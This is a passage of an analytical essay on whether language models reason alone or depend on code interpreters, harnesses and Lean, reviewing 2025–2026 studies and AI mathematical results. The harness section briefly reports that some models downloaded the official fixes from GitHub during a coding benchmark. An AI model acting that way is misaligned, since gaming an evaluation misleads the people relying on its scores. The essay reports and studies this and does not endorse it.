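*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on many more tasks. It tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,113 problems of 40 kinds, such as arithmetic, text search and route planning. The models got 17.2% of answers right when they reasoned in ordinary language, and 17.4% when they wrote a Python program and worked out its output themselves. When Python ran the same programs, 48.8% of answers were right.

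Writing code instead of prose therefore made no measurable difference until a computer executed it. The gain from execution is the share of problems on which only Python got the right answer, minus the share on which only the model did:

$$33.1\% - 1.6\% = 31.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

When Python ran the programs, 48.8% produced the right answer, so the models went wrong on about two thirds of the correct programs.

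Most of these models were small or dated by 2026. Every model scored zero on ten of the 40 kinds of problems, including some sorting tasks, even when Python ran the code, which suggests a problem with the answer format or the scoring. Newer models gained less from having Python run their code. On a subset of the problems, GPT-5.4 got 41.4% right by following its own code and 54.0% when Python ran it. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are 73.4% and 77.5%, but they cover fewer than half of the problems in that subset. The gain may be smaller because newer models follow a procedure more accurately, though Koplow's results show that even Opus 4.8 needs the interpreter once the procedure is long enough.

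### Apple's puzzles with Python

Apple had not let models solve its puzzles by running code. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) allowed this for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and for Qwen 3 with and without thinking. They ran each model five times on each puzzle size. Without tools, no model solved the Tower of Hanoi with nine or more disks. With Python, every model solved it every time, up to the largest size of 13 disks. When the models wrote code and followed it themselves instead of running it, they again failed at nine disks. A scratchpad that let them continue a long answer over five rounds didn't help with nine disks either, which is further evidence that output limits were not the main problem.

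The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models had surely seen its solution many times. Blocks World is a better test of whether they can write a program for a puzzle. Both reasoning models solved every size in all five runs. At every size, V3 succeeded in one run out of five and Qwen 3 without thinking succeeded in two. This pattern makes sense if each program worked for either all sizes or none. With an interpreter, a bigger puzzle was no harder, and success depended on whether the model had understood the puzzle well enough to write the right program.

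No model solved Checker Jumping with three or more checkers of each color, even with Python. Three red and three blue checkers on seven spaces can form only 140 arrangements, and a short program can try them all, so the models must have gotten the rules or the required format wrong in their code. Song and colleagues instead treat this as a reasoning task that models still cannot do with tools.

The River Crossing results are unreliable. R1 with Python scored four out of five at every size up to 13 pairs, but Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which make puzzles with more than five pairs unsolvable. Something must therefore have gone wrong with the scoring of the larger puzzles.

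### Solutions that are too long to write

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer a mathematical argument that tools enlarge the set of solutions a model can reach. They count a solution as reachable if the model produces it with at least some minimum probability ε. Suppose a solution contains a random number of $m$ bits that only an outside source can supply. A model with access to the source can copy the number, but a model without access has to guess it, so

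$$P_{\text{without}} = P_{\text{with}} \times 2^{-m}$$

If the number is long enough, the probability of success without the tool falls below any given ε > 0. The proof is sound but shows little about carrying out rules, because the model lacks the number and no amount of reasoning could produce it.

Their argument about length is more relevant. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, and one that checks a billion takes no more. A model that does the checking in writing uses tokens for every number. Whatever the limit on a model's text, some problems are too large to work through in writing, but the program still fits.

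The advantage disappears if the program's output is long, because Lin and Xu count the tool's output toward the limit. A program that prints the 32,767 moves for 15 disks into the model's text uses about as many tokens as a model that writes the moves itself. Their theorem also compares two ways of carrying out the same method, but a model without tools may be able to use a shorter method. For example, it can add the numbers from 1 to ten million with the formula $n(n+1)/2$ instead of a loop.

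Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python and let it try each of 512 hard competition problems 256 times. It solved 15.4% of the 512 problems (assuming the percentage is of the whole set) that the original model never solved in as many attempts, and failed on only 1.8% that the original had solved. The original model had neither tools nor the extra training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Lin and Xu also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suits computation. Even on the least suitable problems, the model with Python solved about 9 percentage points more. In one case it derived a candidate answer from a simple example, tested it numerically on others, and then looked for an algebraic proof.

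### When a calculator makes a model worse

A tool can lower accuracy on easy problems. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) added text to grade-school word problems that was related to the topic but irrelevant to the solution. Models solved the problems either by writing out their steps or by working as agents with a calculator. GPT-4.1-mini got 90.7% right with written steps and 76.6% with the calculator. Qwen3-32B fell from 91.4% to 75.8%, and Qwen3-4B from 85.4% to 52.1%.

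Zhang and colleagues call this loss a tool-use tax, and they split it into parts by introducing the tool in stages. First the model had to answer in the format used for tool calls, but without a tool. Then it could call a calculator that returned nothing useful, and finally a working one. For GPT-4.1-mini, in percentage points, this gives

$$\underbrace{-4.0}_{\text{format}} \; \underbrace{-\,37.9}_{\text{calling a dummy tool}} \; \underbrace{+\,27.8}_{\text{real results}} = -14.1$$

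The paper attributes the loss in the middle figure to the calling procedure itself. I think this overstates the procedure's effect, because a model that relies on a broken calculator will get wrong answers for that reason alone. If the middle figure were smaller, the gain from real results would be smaller by the same amount, so the net loss would still be 14 points.

The distracting text does not seem to be the cause, because GPT-4.1-mini lost 17.8 points by using the calculator even on the original problems, more than its average loss across all versions. A better explanation is that these models didn't need a calculator, and using it disrupted a method that already worked. By writing out their steps, the models had already solved 90 to 95% of the problems that they got wrong with the dummy calculator but right with the working one. The two Qwen models most often failed by stopping before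 they had done all the necessary calculations. A simple check that sometimes forced Qwen3-4B to take another step before answering raised its score on a test sample from 50.6% to 69.1%.

In *MathConstraint*, tools also made some 2026 models less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on the easier set of puzzles fell from 82.7% to 71.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often used up its rounds without submitting an answer. The harness then searched its last message for one, and found a correct answer in only 19 of 180 such cases. GPT-5.5 also failed to submit in 88 cases, but its last message contained a correct answer in 67 of them. Whether tools help therefore depends on how well a model has learned to use them and on how hard the problem is.

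### Checking cases instead of proving

A tool can also raise accuracy while making the argument worse. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. One asks for the smallest possible value of

$$\frac{a}{b^3+4} + \frac{b}{c^3+4} + \frac{c}{d^3+4} + \frac{d}{a^3+4}$$

where the four numbers are not negative and add up to 4. If all four are 1, the sum is 0.8. If $a$ and $b$ are 2 and the others 0, it is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. A model with Python tried various patterns and random values, found nothing below 2/3 and declared this the minimum. The answer is correct, but trying cases can't show that no smaller value exists.

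Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this tool-induced myopia, because the model considers only what the tool can compute. They present a calculus solution that the same model wrote without tools as a better example. But as printed, that solution considers only one symmetric point away from the boundary, so it isn't a complete proof either.

On 1,000 of the problems, Python raised the average accuracy of seven models from 37.6% to 43.3%. o4-mini improved the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then had GPT-5 compare the reasoning behind correct answers. On average, it picked the solution without tools in 52.4% of the comparisons, a small difference, but for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 it more often picked the solution with tools. Most models made logical mistakes and unjustified assumptions somewhat more often with Python.

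Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found myopia in about 55% of "high-risk" cases. They checked ten solutions per model by hand, which they had picked because other measures already pointed to weak reasoning, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common myopia is in general.

The habit of relying on code results instead of deriving the solution can be changed fairly easily. One added sentence told GPT-4.1 to treat the results of its code only as hints and derive the solution mathematically. With that sentence, its tool-assisted solutions won 52.7% of comparisons, up from 45.6%, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Further training on examples of good and bad tool use raised the win rate to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%. In research mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean would reject an argument that only tried cases.

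### Who chooses, who translates and who executes

Solving a problem with a tool involves choosing a method, translating the problem into a form the tool accepts, and executing the steps. With a calculator, the model does everything except the individual arithmetic operations. When it writes a Python program, it specifies the whole procedure and the interpreter runs it. Koplow's small models wrote such programs correctly but could not carry out the steps themselves, which confirms that writing a rule and carrying it out are separate abilities.

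A SAT solver takes over more of the work, because the model only has to state the conditions and the solver finds a solution using search methods its programmers built in. This is closer to the division of labor that Marcus recommends, with the network interpreting the problem and a symbolic system reasoning about it. In *MathConstraint*, some models relied on solvers more than others. Grok 4.20 used the Z3 solver in 44% of its Python calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a solver in some calls, but in 60% of them it ran plain loops that tried one possibility after another. Sonnet gained more from tools than any other model, so a model can benefit greatly from tools without leaving the choice of method to a solver.

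Once a computer executes the steps, most remaining errors come from the model's choice of method or its translation of the problem into code. Of the failed programs that Tong and colleagues examined, 70% ran normally but returned a wrong answer, 12% crashed, 9% had syntax errors and 9% exceeded time limits. A model can often fix a crash because the crash produces an error message. If the program solves a slightly different problem from the one in the question, Python runs it without error and returns an answer that looks as trustworthy as a correct one.

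## What the harness contributes when the model stays the same

Besides connecting a model to its tools, a harness may shorten a conversation that has grown too long, prompt a model that gives up early to keep working, or have copies of the model criticize each other's answers. None of this requires any calculation about the problem itself, so a harness can improve results without carrying out the problem's rules. But it can also contain those rules, if someone has written the solution method into its code.

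### Two kinds of comparison

Researchers can measure how much the harness matters for a model by running that model in several harnesses. They can also keep the harness fixed and change the model to see how much the model matters. Comparing Claude in Claude Code with GPT in OpenAI's Codex can't separate the two effects, because both the model and the harness change.

In most recent tests, the model matters more than the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, where five harnesses for the same model scored within 4.9 points of each other, while twelve models in the same harness were spread over 16.8 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks and found that the range among models was 5.2 times the range among harnesses. The two ranges are closer on the public leaderboard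 of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software bugs. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best and worst harnesses for one model are 19.4 points apart there, compared with a range of 22.8 points among Claude models in one harness.

These ranges depend on which models and harnesses are compared, and one badly connected harness can widen them a lot. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Scores also vary by chance. Ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

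### Elaborate harnesses and a bare command line

Liu and Han therefore ran the same setups again and used the reruns as a baseline. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. In early trials with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

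No harness was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 95.1% of 391 bugs in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. On the 45 hardest bugs, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share that changed when the same harness was run again.

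This is the right test of Marcus's reading of Claude Code, and the result counts against his view of the code around the model. It doesn't show that symbolic tools are unimportant, because a model with only a command line can still run Python, compilers and tests.

Some pairings did differ. The share of bugs Qwen3.8-27B fixed was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when its response hits the length limit. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fixed 27 of the hardest bugs in each of its two OpenCode runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent.

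METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing these products with two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the harness executes the winner. When METR resampled its data many times, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

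Outside programming, *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested eight models in a plain loop and in a harness built for accountants. Only Grok 4.5 had a gain, 7.5 points, that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a larger gap for Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

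### What feedback from a proof checker supplies

Most of these harnesses share the parts that matter most, a loop and a way to run code. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *AutoformBench*, removed such parts one at a time. Their 341 tasks come from 24 advanced mathematical sources. The model receives a theorem stated in Lean, along with the source's proof in ordinary language, and has to write a proof that Lean accepts. It can edit files, search Lean's library of known results, test fragments of code and compile the whole project. On a fixed set of 72 tasks, the two models tested solved these numbers:

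| Condition | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 36–38 | 43–44 |
| No library search | 35 | 44 |
| No testing of fragments | 36 | 45 |
| No compiling of the project | 24 | 39 |
| Neither way of running Lean | 1 | 4 |
| File operations only | 1 | 1 |

The loop adds almost nothing here unless the model can run Lean, either by compiling the project or by testing fragments. Each method can partly replace the other. When Sol couldn't compile the project directly, it used the fragment tester to do the same job on 26 of the 72 tasks.

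Lean checked the final submission in every condition, so models could always leave routine steps for Lean to fill in automatically. The one advantage of the models with full tools was that they saw Lean's error messages while they could still revise their proofs. This matters because the proofs are long. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main test, needed a median of 300 lines. A model that gets each line right 99% of the time would write 300 correct lines only 5% of the time. With error messages, it can find the bad lines and fix them one by one.

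The mathematics seems to come mostly from the model. Opus 5 solved 204 of the 341 tasks with access to the source's proof and 200 without it. Lean rejects wrong steps, but it doesn't provide a strategy or useful intermediate results.

Opus 5 also worked on all 341 tasks in Claude Code, with web access and helper agents turned off. It solved 218, compared with 211 in the benchmark's simple loop. It solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code and 13 only in the loop, a split that could easily be chance. In 18 of those 20 tasks, the model followed the same mathematical approach in both harnesses but stopped too early in the simple loop.

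Models often stopped early. If a model stopped before spending a tenth of its $200 budget, the loop sent the message "You have not worked hard enough on this problem yet" and made it continue. Arnal and colleagues calculate that without this rule, Gemini 3.7 Flash would have solved 138 tasks instead of 179, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 141 instead of 180. The message contains no mathematics, so the models must already have been able to solve these extra tasks with the tools they had.

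Whether the model can run a check matters more than who writes it. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model repair faulty scientific programs. In every attempt, the model could run Python and had written checks, such as a limit on how far a result may deviate from an equation. In half of the attempts, it also received the checks as finished programs. It succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts with these programs and 26 of 30 without them. On another twelve tasks, it succeeded in 13 of 24 attempts both with and without them. The finished checks helped more on five tasks with different faulty programs (7 of 10 successes with them, 3 of 10 without), but Ning and colleagues had already used those tasks while developing the checks.

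### Keeping the model's own reasoning

The largest effect of a harness on a current model comes from memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to discover. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, at first ran every model in a deliberately plain harness that let the model keep notes between moves but discarded the reasoning behind each move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with a second harness that keeps the reasoning and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second, and the cost fell from about $26,000 to $17,000. Its best score was 99.9%, at a slightly lower effort setting.

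OpenAI had pointed out the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the same two changes. The plain harness had also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol lost its early moves as well as its reasons for them.

The second harness does no calculation about the games. It lets the model read text it wrote earlier, as a chain of thought does within a single answer. A 36-point gain from a harness is therefore not evidence that the rules run outside the model. Nobody outside OpenAI, including ARC Prize, can check what the retained reasoning contains.

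ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. Python carries out many of the steps in this setup, and ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together.

### Calling the same model again

*Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti, 2025) describes a harness whose tools are further calls to the same model. The model can call tools that analyze the question, provide similar problems with solutions, check its reasoning so far, or send it back to an earlier step. Each call uses a fresh copy of the model with its own instructions, and the harness adds the reply to the main text. On 30 problems from AIME 2024, a difficult high-school competition, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, or from 8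 problems to 13. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 13.1% to 29.8%, but the small Qwen2.5-7B gained only about 2 points.

The design doesn't fully rule out help from outside computation, though it is meant to. Ebouky and colleagues let the models generate code as another tool, although the prompt told them to use Python only for calling the other tools. The extra calls also produce more text, and no control condition had the same amount of text without the tools.

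Putting similar instructions into a single prompt helped less than making separate calls. On an easier set of 50 problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.8% by itself, 66.0% with one long prompt and 80.0% with separate calls. On AIME, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6% without a harness, slightly more than GPT-4.1 with one. Through reinforcement learning, o1-preview had apparently learned to do in one long chain of thought what GPT-4.1 did with the harness.

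Other harnesses combine planning with outside information, which makes it harder to tell what caused their gains. In *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026) had GPT-4o plan, query a database of facts and revise its plan. Its accuracy on questions about events rose from 47.5% to 67.5%, though access to the facts alone may explain the gain. The time per question rose from 8 seconds to more than 5 minutes. Planning and web search brought no consistent gain in writing persuasive replies to Reddit posts, but the scoring only measured how many words a reply shared with human replies.

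### Harnesses that contain the method

Sometimes the harness carries out the rules. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for the small model GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of these harnesses, GPT-5.4-mini beat the full GPT-5.4, which had no harness, on all four benchmarks. The automatically built harnesses did best where they could turn the reasoning into fixed code, and lagged behind a human-designed one where they couldn't. This supports Marcus's view of where the rules run, although language models worked out and wrote the rules.

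A method built into a harness works only on the problems it fits. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-built harness on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize kept such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the intelligence of the people who designed the harness.

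A harness can also help one model and hinder another. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a program that adapted harnesses to particular models for the task of fixing security flaws. One harness, built for Muse-Glimmer-30B, raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 points because it contained general repair procedures that Gemma lacked. The same harness lowered the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 points.

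Gains from automatically improved harnesses also need checking. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined 21 cases in which such a harness had significantly raised the score on the problems used to develop it. In 14 of them, more than half the gain came from overfitting to those problems or from using more computation. In one set of 35 multiple-choice questions, 21 included the option that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proven. That option was always right, so a harness could raise the score just by favoring it.

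### Whether stronger models gain less

If harnesses mainly make up for models' weaknesses, their benefit should shrink as models improve. Hu and colleagues note that on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the harness OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own tests on SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points with the oldest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the newest.

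The result was the opposite on ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate a whole program from scratch. Weaker models gained nothing from OpenCode, and only the newest models benefited consistently. Claude Code raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 52.3. When Hu and colleagues added components one by one, helper agents designed for the task produced the largest gain. Compressing the conversation lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because it removed details the model needed later. All the models in this study ran with thinking turned off, so current reasoning models may depend less on the harness.

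Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered the prediction of shrinking gains and then rejected it based on the results. He tested five models in three harnesses on questions that require web research and reading files. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 6 points for GPT-5.5 but 28 for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures halves it. The simplest harness also used a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

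*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested small models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights, and found no clear trend in the harness's advantage as model size increased. The data are consistent with a rise or a fall, depending on how one measures the advantage.

The trend seems to depend on what the harness provides. AutoformBench's harness summarizes the conversation when it becomes too long for the model to read. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 101 of its 180 tasks only after such a summary, while GPT-6 Astra finished all 281 of its successful proofs before needing one. But on ARC-AGI-3, Astra gained even more points than Sol when the harness kept its reasoning, though the two were tested on different games. A better model can learn to persist and work concisely, but it can't recover text that the harness has deleted.

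### Training a model to replace its harness

Developers could also train a model on records of its own work in a harness, so that it no longer needs the harness. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, explain why this may fail. Suppose a model can only answer whether there is a direct flight from one city to another. A harness can use it to find out whether any route leads from city $s$ to city $t$. It keeps a list $R$ of the cities reached so far and extends the list in rounds:

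$$R_0 = \{s\}, \qquad R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{v : \text{the model confirms a flight from some } u \in R_k \text{ to } v\}$$

With $n$ cities, the list is complete after at most $n-1$ rounds, and a route exists if $t$ is on it. The harness carries out the search, and the model only looks up single flights. As with the shuffled cups, if a similar conjecture holds, no network of fixed depth and polynomial size can answer the whole question for maps of every size, either in one forward pass or with a very short chain of thought.

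Their experiments support this. Tiny networks trained on the records of a search harness stayed well below the harness's accuracy when they were the same size as the network inside it, however much training data they had. Larger networks matched it. Gai and colleagues then tested Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics in a harness that generates many solutions and merges them. It reached 43.6% with 85 calls per problem, while the same model trained to do the work in a single pass leveled off at about 36%. A model with 4 billion weights closed the gap.

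A longer chain of thought can also provide the gain that a harness does. In a test on arithmetic with remainders, a small network that learned to write out more of the steps matched, and then exceeded, a network with a shorter chain and a search harness. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem would suggest this result, since a model with enough room can write down the list of cities itself.

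## How the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 were obtained

A long proof is a demanding test of written reasoning, because every step must follow from earlier ones and one uncorrected error can invalidate hundreds of pages. Between July 2025 and November 2026, language models went from high-school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. But a finished proof doesn't show whether the model reasoned alone or had help from a proof checker, a search engine or many copies of itself.

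The table gives the conditions behind the best-known results. "Not stated" marks information missing from the developers' announcements and the press reports.

| Result | Available during the search | Checked by | Attempts or agents | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 olympiad | Lean | Lean | Large automated search | People translated the problems into Lean |
| OpenAI's olympiad gold, 2025 | Text only, no code or internet | Three former medalists | Not stated, possibly several agents | None reported |
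| Unit distance problem, May 2026 | No harness for searching proof strategies; tools not stated | Outside mathematicians | Not stated | Choice of problems |
| Cycle double cover, 2026 | Helper agents; tools not stated | Not stated | Up to 64 agents, told to spend at least 8 hours | A prompt that urged persistence |
| Ten Astra results, August 2026 | Not stated | Lean, afterward | Not stated | Help with the manuscripts |
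| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Not stated | Lean, afterward | 88 hours, 2.7 million messages | Choice of problem and resources |
| OpenAI's October 2026 release | Not stated | Lean, for 42% of results | About 4,000 problems, mostly one agent each | Mostly a single prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Not stated | Lean and independent checkers | Not stated | Repeated guidance from an expert |

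The tools available during the search matter most for deciding where the rules ran, and only the two olympiad rows give a clear answer.

### Lean during the search and Lean at the end

A system can consult Lean throughout its search for a proof, or someone can use Lean to check a proof that already exists.

Suppose a system is proving that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number $n$. It proposes treating even and odd numbers separately. Lean confirms that these two cases cover every whole number and lists what remains to be proved in each. The system then proposes a next step, and Lean rejects it at once if it is invalid. Lean therefore does much of the work that models tend to get wrong, because it checks every inference and keeps an exact record of what is left to prove.

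OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early system that used Lean to solve high-school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof took this approach much further in 2024. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at that year's olympiad, though people first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some proofs took days. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* classes AlphaProof as a hybrid neurosymbolic system. That seems right, since the network proposed the steps and a symbolic program checked which were valid.

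If Lean only checks a finished proof, it can't have helped to find that proof. But before Lean can check an argument in ordinary language, someone has to translate it into code. Models use Lean's error messages to do this, and in AutoformBench they almost always failed without them. While fixing errors, a model may also fill gaps or replace faulty steps, so the code can prove the theorem even if the original argument was invalid.

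In September 2026 OpenAI announced a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid, break down. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, the search took 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, and formalizing the proof in Lean took 17 more hours. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean certificate is therefore weak evidence about the written proof, and only the written proof could show how well the model reasons without Lean.

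### Nine hours of text

OpenAI's olympiad result of July 2025 is the clearest evidence that a model can produce long valid proofs without tools. An experimental model worked on the six problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, like the human contestants. It had no internet access and could not run code. Three former medalists independently graded its multi-page proofs and judged five of the six correct. Its score of 35 out of 42 was just enough for a gold medal. According to Scientific American, only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher.

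No program caught errors in these proofs while the model was writing them. If 1% of steps contained an uncorrected error, five proofs of 100 steps each would all be valid less than 1% of the time. Unless the proofs needed far fewer steps, the model either made errors much less often or found and fixed most of them itself.

OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone can check them, but outsiders can't check how the model produced them. Gary Marcus, who called the result impressive, asked how the model differed from its predecessors and what each problem cost, and got no answer. The Decoder mentions hints that several agents worked together. If they did, the model may have written many proofs and submitted the best. That would make the result less impressive as a single chain of thought, but the agents would still have had to tell valid proofs from invalid ones by reading them, so they would still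 have applied the rules in text.

### Points at distance one

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an unreleased model had settled a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. He asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give $n - 1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$.

Shrinking the grid gives more. On an ordinary grid, every point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both $5^2 + 0^2$ and $3^2 + 4^2$. If the whole grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and the number of pairs rises to nearly $6n$. Larger distances that arise in more ways do better still. Erdős showed that such grids reach

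$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent slowly shrinks toward 0 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it from doing so. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta = 0.014$ works. At that value, the guaranteed number of pairs per point grows by about 10% whenever the number of points grows a thousandfold.

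Erdős's grids correspond to numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries. It proved that suitable systems exist by using deep results from algebraic number theory, a field that few people had expected to matter for a question about points on a plane.

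OpenAI says that the model was general-purpose and that no harness guided it through possible proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and Bubeck's comments to Quanta Magazine imply that Lean was not used. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the model could run code or search the web. Either could have helped it find facts or test examples, but testing examples could not have replaced the deduction, because the proof covers infinitely many arrangements. OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of thinking, but didn't say how many attempts preceded the first success.

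The olympiad and unit distance proofs are hard to reconcile with the claim that models lose track of any long argument. They are weaker evidence about long mechanical procedures, which a model could still get wrong even if it were excellent at proofs. Someone writing a proof can choose a short route and cite a known theorem in place of fifty pages of argument, but the Tower of Hanoi takes a fixed minimum number of moves, however much the player knows.

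### Sixty-four agents and some encouragement

For its next well-known result, on the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI used a more elaborate setup and published the prompt. A graph here is a set of dots connected by lines, and a cycle is a route along the lines that returns to its start. The conjecture, from the 1970s, is that every graph has a collection of cycles that together use every line exactly twice, unless a single line is the only link between two parts of the graph. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, because each edge borders two faces.

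Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proved the conjecture. The prompt included instructions to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents, not to dismiss the problem just because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that most of the prompt served to make the model put in the effort.

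Most of this harness therefore did what the "work harder" message did in AutoformBench. The parallel agents may have contributed more, since agents that read each other's work can catch false proofs and invented references. But these agents were copies of a language model, and nothing in the published account suggests that a symbolic program did the reasoning.

### Hundreds of proofs

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. One result is about points where every pair is connected by a colored line. With six points and two colors, some triangle always has three sides of the same color. With more colors, more points can avoid such a triangle, and the model proved that the largest number of points that can do so grows faster than exponentially with the number of colors.

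For all ten results, the model found an argument, people used the same model to turn it into a manuscript, and the model then formalized the argument in Lean, which checked it. The announcement doesn't rule out that the model also used Lean or other tools earlier. OpenAI took responsibility for the manuscripts but attributed the mathematical arguments to the model.

The much larger October release contained 722 papers on 372 problems, and most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. That is too little computing for huge teams of agents, but the model may still have used tools, because an agent can usually run code.

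In the most striking result, the model proved that no zero of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has a real part above 7/8. This means that the number of primes below $x$ differs from its predicted value by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. The 199-page proof has a Lean version, and human experts have also worked through the argument, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports. OpenAI said that the proof did not come from the standard procedure, so the three-hour average does not apply to it.

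Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By October 10, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Those 17 are a small share of the 372, but readers could not have gone through many of the 722 papers in that little time. An error in one proof could also undermine others. A 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution, relied on two other results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed. In November the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that several AI results had needed retractions, none of them with a Lean certificate. Models working in ordinary language evidently still make mistakes without detecting them.

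### Failures that stay out of sight

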